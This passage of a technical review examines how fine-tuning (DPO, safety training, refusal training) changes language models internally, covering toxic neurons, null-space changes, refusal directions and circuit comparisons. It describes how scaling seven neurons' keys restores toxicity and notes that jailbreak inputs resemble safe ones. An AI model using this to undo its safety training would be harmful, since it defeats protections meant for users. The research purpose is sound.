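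Lee and colleagues call this an offset that bypasses the toxic neurons. In this report's terms, a change earlier in the network suppresses those neurons.

### What reviving seven neurons proves

If the toxic neurons are intact and just receive too little input, making them more sensitive should bring the toxicity back. In the DPO-trained model, Lee and colleagues selected the seven neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe and multiplied their keys by ten. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the original model's 0.453, while the quality of ordinary text stayed the same.

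This is good evidence that training did not erase the neurons' ability to produce toxic text. The edit changed only how strongly seven neurons respond. It left their value vectors, and all the later layers that turn those vectors into words, as they were in the trained model.

It also suggests that the bypass was incomplete. Multiplying k by ten does not change the sign of k · x, so the edit mostly makes a neuron fire harder on inputs where k · x is already positive. The shifted residual stream must therefore still have matched some of these keys, at least weakly. Lee and colleagues describe the edit as enlarging the region in which the neurons fire. This does happen for neurons whose constant term in GPT-2 is negative, since scaling the key lets them fire on some new inputs.

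The test does not prove that DPO lowered toxicity by quietening these neurons. If training had left them unchanged and strengthened another part of the network that makes toxic words less likely, making seven toxic neurons ten times as sensitive could have outweighed that effect and raised the score in the same way. The close match between 0.458 and 0.453 adds little evidence, since a different factor or number of neurons would have given a different score. To find out how much the toxic neurons contributed, one has to apply DPO's change to those neurons, and nothing else, in the original model.

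### Most of the effect lies elsewhere

Yang and colleagues, including the GPT-2 study's first author, Andrew Lee, ran this experiment on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They trained each model with DPO on the same pairs. Then, in each base model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons closest to a toxicity probe to their average values after DPO.

If quietening toxic neurons were the main mechanism, this should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The figures were 20% in GPT-2 medium and under 2% in the other models for a stricter selection of neurons, those with at least one toxic word among the ten tokens they promote most.

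The scores in the two studies are not directly comparable because Lee and colleagues used Perspective API, an online toxicity detector, while Yang and colleagues used Detoxify, a classifier based on a small language model. On the same 1,199 prompts, GPT-2 medium before fine-tuning scores 0.453 with Perspective API and 0.545 with Detoxify. The percentages are safer to compare because each relates two scores from the same tool.

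To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much every MLP neuron writes along the toxicity direction. A neuron with activation m and value vector v writes m · a, where a = v · w is the alignment of v with w, the probe scaled to length 1. Because m can be negative, a neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity can still write towards it. Sorting neurons by the signs of a and m gives four groups in which DPO can lower the total. In the group labels, T means toxic-aligned and A means anti-toxic-aligned, while P and N mean a positive or negative activation before training. The numbers are invented.

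| Group | Alignment a | Activation m, before → after | Writing m · a, before → after | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | +2 | 0.50 → 0.40 | +1.0 → +0.8 | Weaker toxic writing |
| AN | −2 | −0.10 → −0.05 | +0.2 → +0.1 | Weaker toxic writing |
| TN | +2 | −0.10 → −0.15 | −0.2 → −0.3 | Stronger anti-toxic writing |
| AP | −2 | 0.50 → 0.60 | −1.0 → −1.2 | Stronger anti-toxic writing |

The four neurons' combined output along the toxicity direction was 0 before training and −0.6 after it. Half of that change comes from weaker writing towards toxicity and half from stronger writing away from it. The seven-neuron account covers only group TP. A neuron in AN wrote towards toxicity before training and does so less strongly afterwards, although Yang and colleagues describe both anti-toxic-aligned groups as promoting anti-toxicity. Their description fits the direction of the groups' value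 vectors.

Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of the most anti-toxic vectors and found that many of them then promoted swear words. At least some of these vectors therefore work by making swear words less likely, so "anti-toxic" does not imply that a vector promotes polite language.

They then patched whole groups into the base models, using the neurons in each group that had moved away from toxicity. These are the toxicity scores:

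| Model | Base | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | TP and AN patched | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.216 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.337 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.307 | 0.138 |

In GPT-2 medium, reducing how strongly two groups of neurons (TP and AN) write toward toxicity reproduces 98% of DPO's effect. The original study was therefore roughly right about the kind of change in its own model, though the change involved far more neurons than the few most toxic ones. In Llama, the same reduction reproduces only 12% of the effect, and adding stronger anti-toxic writing brings the total to 85%. Gemma and Mistral lie in between, at 62% and 63%.

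These shares do not cleanly separate the groups' contributions, because the team added the groups in only one order and their effects are not additive. In Mistral, patching all of group TP, about 70,000 neurons, lowered toxicity less than patching the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons. The patched values were also averages over all prompts and tokens, so they omit how a neuron's activation varies with the text.

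Patching all four groups can reduce toxicity more than DPO does because it leaves out the neurons that contributed more to toxicity after training. Only 52% to 58% of MLP neurons contributed less. When Yang and colleagues patched in only the neurons that contributed more, toxicity rose in every model, reaching 0.853 in GPT-2 medium.

The neuron groups may not be specific to DPO. Across neurons, the correlation between the change in activation and alignment with the probe was at most 0.004, and Yang and colleagues call the changes largely random. If they are, almost any fine-tuning might leave about half the neurons writing less toxicity, and patching in only that half would probably lower the toxicity score. A very weak tendency can still have a large effect when it adds up over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text and sorting its neurons in the same way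 would show how much of the pattern is specific to DPO.

A further experiment partly addresses this doubt because it did not use the activations after DPO. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons in each group most aligned with the probe and changed their activations by 1% in the direction that lowers toxic writing. The toxicity scores were between 0.125 and 0.241, as low as DPO's or lower in all four models, but the models became somewhat worse at continuing ordinary text. Tiny changes across much of the network are evidently enough to match DPO's score, though this does not show that DPO works the same way.

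Even with the correction, the toxic neurons survive training. In all four models, the value vectors before and after training had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Training suppressed an existing mechanism, but it also amplified an opposing one that the base model already had. Anyone judging how secure the change is would therefore miss most of what training did if they checked only a short list of toxic neurons.

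### Safety training and the null space

Refusing a dangerous request is harder than avoiding rude words, because it depends on what the request means as a whole. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built artificial data that works the same way. Each input had task tokens, which told a small transformer how to transform a string, followed by the string. Whether the input counted as unsafe depended on the combination of task and string.

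Researchers first trained a model to carry out every task, then trained it to answer unsafe inputs with a single "null" token and safe ones as before. They compared three methods for the second step: supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, DPO, and an unlearning method that also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer. Afterwards, the model's activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers.

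To see what produced the clusters, they examined how training had changed the first weight matrix of the MLPs in the last two layers:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

A small example shows the pattern they found. A layer turns two numbers (a, b) into three, (a, b, 0), so its third output is always zero. The output directions that a matrix W cannot produce form the null space of its transpose, Wᵀ. Suppose b is large only for unsafe requests, and fine-tuning changes the output to (a, b, b). The safe input (1, 0) still gives (1, 0, 0), but the unsafe input (1, 1) now gives (1, 1, 1) instead of (1, 1, 0). Later layers can use the third number as a signal to refuse.

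The trained models showed both parts of this pattern. The outputs of ΔW lay mostly in directions that the old matrix could not produce. ΔW also responded strongly to unsafe inputs, while its effect on safe ones was close to zero. This difference was clearest with DPO and with a higher learning rate.

Some of the first result would occur by chance, because the first matrix of an MLP usually has about four times as many outputs as inputs, which leaves most output directions outside its range. The comparison with a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions is therefore essential. In that model, a much smaller share of the changes lay in the null space.

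An intervention by Jain, Lubana and colleagues also supports this account. They set the weights to W_before + α · ΔW, where ΔW is the change made by fine-tuning, and varied α. Raising α from 0 to 1 mainly changed what the model did with unsafe inputs. Raising it above 1 made supervised fine-tuning, the weakest of the three methods, considerably more robust without harming performance on safe inputs. Requests that get past safety training tend to produce activations like those of safe inputs, so the added transformation has little effect on them.

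In the example, the old outputs a and b remain after training alongside the new signal. This looks like a wrapper that responds to unsafe inputs. But as in some of the letter-counting experiments, the task partly ensured that the old capability would survive, because the model still needed the same string transformations for safe inputs.

The team found similar patterns in Llama-2 and Llama-3 when they compared the base models with Meta's chat versions. The differences in weights are harder to attribute to safety training here, because the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

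### Does the training method change how a model refuses?

In the artificial task, safety training changed the activations for unsafe inputs until one direction accounted for about 62% of their variance, compared with 12% for safe inputs. Similarly, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusals in chat models depend heavily on a single "refusal direction", which researchers find by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

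The refusal direction seems to be largely a product of fine-tuning. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with fine-tuned versions. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar before and after fine-tuning, but the refusal direction was not. Adding a fine-tuned model's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse, while adding the base model's direction to the fine-tuned model had little effect. The base model can evidently refuse when given the right signal. However, this may only mean that it can continue a text already heading towards "I'm sorry", and the added vector may supply most of what is missing.

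The wording of the training answers also seems to shape the refusal direction. Labunets (2026, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*) found that when a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model learns the first token of a refusal, the resulting changes in its activations partly line up with the refusal direction. These changes are concentrated in a few directions when most refusals in the training data open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", and more varied openings can spread them out.

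In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested whether different training methods lead to different mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained each base model in three ways: with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and with ORPO, a preference method that, unlike DPO, uses no frozen copy of the starting model. In all three models, ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO gave refusal directions more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning.

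Patching between harmful and harmless prompts showed which components affected refusal. An effect of 1 would mean that a component accounts for the whole difference between the two kinds of prompt, and a negative effect means that it works against refusal. In Llama, the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning came from one attention head in layer 30 (−0.33). After training with reasoning, it came from the MLP in layer 31 (+0.90), and after ORPO the effects were spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread the effect fairly evenly over the tested components, while training with reasoning made it uneven. In Qwen, the effects came mainly from MLPs regardless of the training method.

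The architecture therefore matters as well as the training method, and parts of the mechanism are common to all methods. The head in layer 30 of Llama worked against refusal in all three versions, though more weakly after training with reasoning (−0.20) and after ORPO (−0.15). Because this effect appears after all three kinds of training, it may well come from the shared base model.

There are several reasons not to read too much into the differences:

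- The three versions did not behave alike. On one set of harmful prompts, Llama gave unsafe answers to 34% after supervised fine-tuning, 7% after training with reasoning and 1% after ORPO, so some of the internal differences may simply reflect how well each model refuses.
- ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set was not identical to that of the other two methods.
- A model that reasons before it answers may settle on a refusal only after some reasoning, and this could change the refusal direction even if the later steps are the same.
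- Nguyen and colleagues used one random seed, and they report that 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma model.

Different refusal directions do not necessarily mean different mechanisms either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that distinct refusal directions produce the same refusal rate but different styles of refusal. That would fit a shared mechanism that determines whether the model refuses, with the choice of direction mainly affecting the style.

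Conversely, models that refuse equally often can differ internally. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pre-training. After supervised fine-tuning, they refused at about the same rate, but their refusal rates diverged after the same DPO recipe. The DPO comparison used a single run per version. If the result holds up, a training method's effect on refusal also depends on differences in the starting model that don't show up in its refusal rate.

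### Localised wrappers and distributed offsets

In the letter-counting models of 2023, removing 5 to 15 neurons could bring back an old skill, whereas in GPT-2 medium, DPO spread its changes over every layer. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from DPO's penalty on departures from the starting model (the KL penalty), which may discourage any one weight from moving far. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it may be able to make large changes in a few places. Yang and colleagues also consider the penalty a likely cause of the small, distributed changes.

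The conjecture is plausible, but the penalty applies to the model's *outputs*, so any pressure towards small changes in every weight is indirect. A large change in one neuron incurs the same penalty as many small changes if both produce the same output probabilities.

Later results also count against the penalty as the main cause. Of the three methods that Jain, Lubana and colleagues compared, only DPO uses a reference model, yet all three made small changes to the MLP weights. ORPO has no reference model, and in Llama it led to a more diffuse refusal circuit than supervised fine-tuning, which has none either. (A diffuse circuit is not quite the same thing as a diffuse change in the weights.)

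Other differences between the studies could explain the contrast at least as well. Turning one count into another is a narrow task that a few neurons can do at the end of the network. Toxic text involves many words in many contexts, and thousands of neurons already make it more or less likely. The optimiser may also matter, because Yang and colleagues used RMSprop, which rescales the update to each weight by the recent size of its gradients. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones, which spreads small changes across the network whatever the loss.

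Part of the contrast may also come from what the researchers measured. The 2023 study looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal restores the old behaviour, while Lee and colleagues looked at where the weights had changed. GPT-2 medium also looks localised when judged by the number of neurons needed to restore the behaviour, since editing seven of its 98,304 neurons was enough to bring the toxicity back. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts nearly every weight a little, so the letter-counting models might look distributed if judged by their weight changes. Both descriptions can be true of one network, as the safety-trained models of Jain, Lubana and colleagues show. The weight changes in those models acted mainly along a few directions, but each direction can involve many neurons.

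To test the conjecture directly, researchers could train the same model several times on the same toxic and clean pairs, varying the strength of the penalty and including one run without it, and take both measurements after each run. If the penalty is responsible, training with a weaker penalty should concentrate the weight changes in fewer places and still reduce toxicity by the same amount.

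## Comparing circuits before and after training

Two models can contain nearly identical neurons and still compute different things, because a component's effect depends on its inputs and on which components use its output. The toxicity studies mostly compared single neurons, so they provide little evidence about changes in these connections. Another approach is to find the circuit for one task in the base model and check whether the same components still perform that task through the same connections after fine-tuning.

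Studies comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning have reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning enhances a circuit the base model already has, while a study of arithmetic published a year later concluded that it forms a new one. Much of the difference comes from how researchers choose tasks and decide what counts as part of a circuit.

### How researchers find a circuit

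Researchers treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one node to any later node that reads its output from the residual stream.

*Path patching* tests one path through this graph at a time. Prakash and colleagues took one of their prompts about seven boxes and made a second version with random objects, labels and question. They ran the model on the first prompt but, along a single path between two nodes, substituted the activations from the second. If the correct answer has probability p before the substitution and p′ after it, the path's score is

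(p′ − p) / p

If the probability of "apple" falls from 0.60 to 0.15, the score is −0.75. Prakash and colleagues began with the heads that affect the output directly and kept those with the most negative scores. They then worked backwards through the network to find the heads that feed into those.

A large model can have over a million edges, so testing them one by one takes too long. *Edge attribution patching* estimates all the effects together from gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as an activation changes. A variant called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, scores each edge as

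score = | (e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(eₖ) |

Here e_clean is the activation on the normal prompt and e_corr is the activation on an altered one, such as a sum with the plus sign changed to a minus. The points e₁ to e_m lie between the two, and ∇L(eₖ) is the gradient of the loss at each point. The result estimates how much the loss would change if the edge carried e_corr instead of e_clean.

The method averages gradients because a single gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If a model is very sure of its answer, slightly changing an activation may make no difference, so the gradient at e_clean is close to zero even when replacing the activation completely would ruin the answer. Gradients taken closer to the replacement value capture this effect.

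### What a faithfulness score measures

Path patching and EAP-IG both produce a ranking, and researchers decide how far down it to go. They then check the result by running the circuit alone. Prakash and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit and calculated

faithfulness = F(C) / F(M)

where F(C) is the accuracy of the circuit and F(M) that of the whole model. In Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, the whole model tracked boxes with an accuracy of 0.82 and the base model's circuit with 0.73. Its faithfulness is therefore 0.73 / 0.82 = 0.89.

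The old circuit explains less of the improvement than that figure suggests. Fine-tuning raised the whole model's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.82, a gain of 0.16, but the old circuit's accuracy rose only from 0.66 to 0.73. The circuit thus accounts for 89% of the final accuracy but 44% of the gain. In the other arithmetic-tuned model, it accounts for 38% of the gain.

### The box-tracking circuit

The table shows accuracy on the box task, where guessing among the seven objects would give 0.14.

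| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Base circuit (72 heads) | Faithfulness of base circuit | Goat circuit (175 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

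Vicuna's high faithfulness is weak evidence about how models improve, because Vicuna hardly improved at this task. The two arithmetic-tuned models are more informative, since they became much better at tracking boxes without being trained on them.

The base circuit works in four stages. For example, a prompt might contain "The apple is in Box F" and end with "Box F contains the". Five heads gather information where the label F first appears. Twenty heads at the second F use this information to work out the position of the matching object. Seven heads that Prakash and colleagues call *position transmitters* then carry that position to the end of the prompt, where forty heads they call *value fetchers* use it to attend to "apple" and copy that word to the output.

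They established most of these roles by patching between prompts. Suppose one prompt puts a document, a pot and a cross in three boxes and asks about the first box, while another lists different objects and asks about the third. If heads carry the object, patching their output from the second prompt into the first should make the model name an object from the second prompt. If they carry a position, the model should answer "cross", the third object in the first prompt. The fetchers behaved as if they carried the object, and most of the heads in the two middle stages behaved as if they carried a position. The role of the five earliest heads is less certain, because Prakash and colleagues inferred it only from where those heads attend.

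Repeating the patching in the fine-tuned models showed that each group had the same role as before, but the fetchers had become better at retrieving the right object.

The larger circuits are harder to interpret because the difference in size comes largely from the cut-offs Prakash and colleagues chose. Path patching has no natural stopping point, so they kept the top 90 heads for the base model and the top 200 for each fine-tuned model, then pruned heads that contributed little, which left 72 and 175. The 175-head circuits roughly contained the 72-head circuit, and they took this as evidence that fine-tuning inserts additional components. But a search that started from 200 heads in the base model might have found a larger circuit there too.

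The claim that the new circuits roughly contained the old one also needs qualifying. In each new circuit, 54 of the 72 old heads reappear in the same group and 18 do not. This overlap is far more than chance, since a random set of 175 of the model's 1,024 heads would contain about 12 of the 72. Some of the 18 have changed group instead of disappearing. Five heads that are value fetchers in the base circuit are listed as position transmitters in Goat's. In FLoat, which was trained on the same data, four of the five are still listed as fetchers. This could be a real difference between the two models, or it could mean that the sorting into groups is imprecise.

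The last column of the table is the best evidence that the extra heads were not new. When Prakash and colleagues kept only Goat's 175 heads in the *base* model, its accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77. This is about two-thirds of the gain from fine-tuning, with no change to the weights. The 72 heads alone reach 0.66, so the extra heads must already help in the base model. Since the whole base model also reaches only 0.66, some of the heads outside those 175 must lower its accuracy. Prakash and colleagues also suspect that some heads work against the right answer. Fine-tuning may have improved box tracking partly by suppressing this interference. However, FLoat's 175 heads raised the base model's accuracy only to 0.69, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which heads are kept.

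### Patching from one model into another

Prakash and colleagues used a method they call *cross-model activation patching* to find out which stage had improved. They ran a fine-tuned model and the base model on the same prompt, then copied the activations of one group of heads at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model.

Patching only the value fetchers' outputs from the fine-tuned model into the base model raised the base model to the fine-tuned model's full accuracy. Patching the position transmitters also gave a substantial gain. The base model's later layers could evidently use the fine-tuned heads' outputs.

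The result is weaker evidence about where training made its changes. The fetchers come last in the circuit, so patching their output also brings in any improvement from earlier components. The fetchers may be doing what they did before, but with better information about position. The gain from patching the transmitters suggests this is part of the explanation. To separate this from a change in the fetchers themselves, one could give the base model's fetchers the fine-tuned model's *inputs*, or transplant only the fetchers' weights.

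### Arithmetic the base model does badly

Llama-7B could already track boxes well above chance, so it had a circuit to enhance. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models directly on tasks with more room for improvement. The tasks were addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, continuing a number sequence, finding a least common multiple, and evaluating a linear function. Their main model, Pythia-1.4B, continued 15.7% of sequences correctly before fine-tuning and up to 92.7% after fine-tuning with LoRA. Its accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 rose from 18.3% to 80.5%.

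They used EAP-IG to find a circuit at each of a series of checkpoints, always keeping 5% of the edges, and defined a change rate for nodes and another for edges:

Δ = (1/n) Σₜ (changes from checkpoint t to t+1) / (number in the initial circuit)

If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges and 100, 60 and 20 of them change over three steps, the rate is 6%, the average per step. In three of the tasks, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. The changes became smaller as accuracy improved and were concentrated in the middle layers. Edges also changed more than nodes with full fine-tuning, with other lightweight training methods, and in two larger models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly reorganises connections, which would count as rewiring in this report.

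Part of this gap between edges and nodes follows from the definitions, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. By the usual way of counting, Pythia-1.4B has about 230,000 edges between some 400 nodes, so a circuit with 5% of the edges has more than 11,000. A typical node could lose most of its edges and remain. An edge with a score near the cut-off can also drop out and return several times, and the formula counts each change. To judge how much of the edge change reflects training, we would need to know how much edges change when the model has learned nothing, for example by repeating the search on the same checkpoint with different prompts.

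There is better evidence that the changes are meaningful. Wang and colleagues identified the five layers whose edges had changed most, then trained the base model again with larger LoRA matrices in those layers. Accuracy on sequences was 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they enlarged the matrices in five random layers instead. With larger matrices throughout, the gap was smaller, at 94.6% against 92.1%. The chosen layers also had their own learning rates, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole advantage. Still, the amount of edge change seems to identify layers where training is useful.

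Wang and colleagues also tested two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, of which Pythia solved 0.9% before fine-tuning. They merged the circuits for the two kinds of operation and compared the result with the circuit for the combined task. The two shared 69 of their 100 highest-scoring edges. In two comparisons between circuits for different simple tasks, the overlap was 51 and 42 edges, so much of the 69-edge overlap comes from what all arithmetic prompts have in common. The rest suggests that the model solves the combined task partly with the circuits for the individual operations.

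The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues also found that the nodes mostly stayed the same, and Prakash and colleagues did not measure how individual edges changed. The studies also used different types of training. Arithmetic training improved box tracking only as a side effect, which is most likely to happen through components that already do something similar, whereas training directly on a task can change any part of the model that helps. Researchers could compare the results directly by applying both methods to the same models, which would mean running the base model's arithmetic circuit unchanged after fine-tuning and counting edge changes in the box-tracking models.

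### A faithful circuit in a failing model

Before fine-tuning, Pythia's circuits had high faithfulness scores even though the model got most answers wrong. Faithfulness exceeded 80% in most tasks, and the lowest figure Wang and colleagues report for their main tasks is 77.5%, for addition and subtraction. These scores raise the question of how a circuit can be faithful for a task the model mostly fails.

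A circuit can be faithful to a model that does the task badly, because Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions, rather than by accuracy. Suppose a model is given "38 + 47 =" and assigns 85 a probability of 0.1, spreading the rest over other numbers of about the right size. A circuit that reproduces this spread is perfectly faithful by this measure. It may contain the parts that process the two numbers, predict that a number should follow and estimate its size, but nothing that adds them.

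Accuracy would not be a better basis here, because if the model and the circuit both perform at chance, the ratio of their accuracies is 1 regardless of which components the circuit contains.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether their circuits were stable by altering some of the prompts and searching again. The circuits in the pre-trained model changed much less than those in a randomly initialised one. This shows that the pre-trained model handles arithmetic prompts systematically, but it could still be guessing the answers systematically.

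The comparison before and after fine-tuning is therefore partly between a circuit for guessing and a circuit for calculating. If so, a large change in edges does not mean that fine-tuning rewired an existing adder. It may have added a new adder that uses some of the same nodes. Pythia solved some of the problems before fine-tuning, including 47% of those with numbers up to 100, so its initial circuits probably mix guessing and calculating. Finding circuits separately for the problems it gets right and those it gets wrong would help to distinguish the two.

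In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) test how much a failing model's circuits reveal. They ranked individual weights in Mistral-7B by their estimated effect on a task, then fine-tuned only the top 20%. If the ranking had found the beginnings of the mechanism, training these weights should work much better than training others. On arithmetic, the models scored 55.8%, compared with 43.8% when the weights were chosen at random. On logical reasoning, the ranked weights did no better than randomly chosen ones, scoring 87.5% against 88.3%.

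Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model very lightly, on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate, and ranked the weights again. Training the weights selected by this second ranking brought arithmetic accuracy to 87.2%. Such light training can hardly have built the mechanism, so the large improvement suggests that the original ranking was fragile. The absolute numbers warrant some caution, since training all the weights with the same settings reached only 15.7%, which is surprisingly poor given that training the best selection gave almost perfect accuracy.

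### Do circuits explain forgetting?

The same methods can show what happens to circuits when a model loses skills. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* asks whether reinforcement learning preserves old skills better than supervised fine-tuning because it does less damage to circuits. The model is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the new task is answering science questions. (Whether reinforcement learning can also build new reasoning mechanisms is a separate question.)

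The team found circuits by learning a mask over the attention heads. They gave the model pairs of chemistry questions that differed in one respect, such as which option was correct or which molecule the question was about. For each head h, the mask mixes the activations from the two questions:

ã_h = (1 − m_h) · a_h(original) + m_h · a_h(altered)

Training the mask adjusts every m_h to make the altered question's answer as likely as possible, while a penalty keeps most mask values near zero. Heads whose m_h ends near 1 form the circuit. The team calls a head vulnerable if its mask value is more than a set margin lower after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning.

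The base model's circuit had 297 of the 576 heads. After supervised fine-tuning, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. After reinforcement learning, it had about 296 and included 68%. In the runs with the highest scores on the new task, the circuit after two epochs included 59.0% of the original heads with supervised fine-tuning and 72.5% with reinforcement learning.

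Circuits this large overlap substantially by chance. A random set of 296 heads would include about 51% of the base circuit, and a random set of 265 about 46%. The overlap exceeds chance by about 17 points for reinforcement learning and only 6 for supervised fine-tuning. If the method were reliable, the 6-point excess would mean that supervised fine-tuning had reorganised the circuit almost completely, but it could equally mean that the mask is noisy. Running the search twice on the unchanged base model would show how much overlap to expect without further training, but the study reports no such comparison.

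According to the method description, reinforcement learning started from the model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. If so, the larger overlap would mean that reinforcement learning brought heads back into the circuit, and so that supervised fine-tuning had not erased them. But the reported curves for both methods start at 100% of the base circuit. In the reinforcement learning run, the overlap fell to 69.8% after one epoch and then rose to 72.5%, which may be recovery or noise.

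The main weakness is that the team looked for circuits on the chemistry questions, while forgetting concerns other skills, such as common-sense reasoning and following instructions. We should expect the chemistry circuit to change when a model learns chemistry. The team reports that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting but gives no scores for the old skills, so readers cannot compare the size of that loss with the loss of heads. The study also covers only one model.

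Earlier work attributed reinforcement learning's advantage in preserving old skills to the way it keeps a model's output probabilities close to those of the base model. Here, the model trained with reinforcement learning had moved further from the base model in KL divergence, yet reportedly retained more of those skills. Similar outputs may therefore be a poor guide to what survives inside the model. To test the circuit explanation, researchers could find the circuit for an old skill in the base model and run it unchanged after each kind of training, using the method Prakash and colleagues applied to tracking the contents of boxes.

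### Turning a language model into a diffusion model

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Developers can make one by retraining an autoregressive model. This retraining changes the model far more than ordinary fine-tuning does, so if training ever replaces circuits on a large scale, it should do so here.

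Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two such pairs, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B. Two of their four tasks can be solved from the preceding text alone: completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to", and naming a year later than one already mentioned. The other two require looking ahead. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 4, 6 and 8 to make 24. In the other, it has to fill in a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

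For each model and task, Kong and colleagues used EAP-IG to select the 1,000 edges with the strongest effect, using 500 examples that both models in the pair had solved. They report the overlap as a Jaccard index J, the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either set. With 1,000 edges in each set, the number shared is 2000 · J / (1 + J). The table lists this number and the average layer of the selected edges' components, weighted by the strength of their effect.

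| Task | Pair | Shared edges | Average layer, original | Average layer, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen / Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Names | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Years | Qwen / Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Years | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen / Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | Qwen / Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
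| Missing phrase | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Models of this size have around a million edges, so two random sets of 1,000 would share about one, and even an overlap of 16 is more than chance. The shared edges were also important on the names task. Ablating them reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4%.

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserves old pathways where the preceding text is enough and reorganises computation where the model has to look ahead. The Countdown results support this well. Few circuit edges survived in either model pair, and the computation moved to much earlier layers. Ablating selected components in layers 2 to 8 of a diffusion model cut its accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while ablating the same number of random or later components left it at 89.4%.

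The other tasks fit this division less well. In the Qwen pair, the missing-phrase task kept more edges than the names task, and in the LLaMA pair the years task lost most of its edges even though it needs no looking ahead. The evidence for two kinds of task therefore comes mainly from depth, and for the missing-phrase task the depth result depends on how many steps the diffusion model gets to fill in the phrase. With three steps, as in the main comparison for the Qwen pair, the average layer was 3.8. With two or four steps it was about 10.6, only three layers earlier than in the original model.

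Retraining also changed several things at once, including the objective, the data and the way the model generates text, so the study cannot show which of them caused the reorganisation. But if even this much retraining leaves some important connections in place, it is less surprising that ordinary fine-tuning usually does too.

### Cut-offs, backup heads and rival circuits

Kong and colleagues report that their circuits depend on choices made during the search. When they altered the names prompts in a different way, the number of shared edges rose to about 560, higher than in either earlier pair. On the years task, using four filling-in steps instead of two reduced the number from 450 to 288. The average layer changed much less in both cases, so a claim about where in a network the computation happens can be safer than one about particular edges.

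Ablation has a different weakness, because other components may take over from the one removed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023, after ablating one attention layer in a language model and finding that another compensated. It happened even in models trained without dropout, which disables random units during training and so encourages redundancy.

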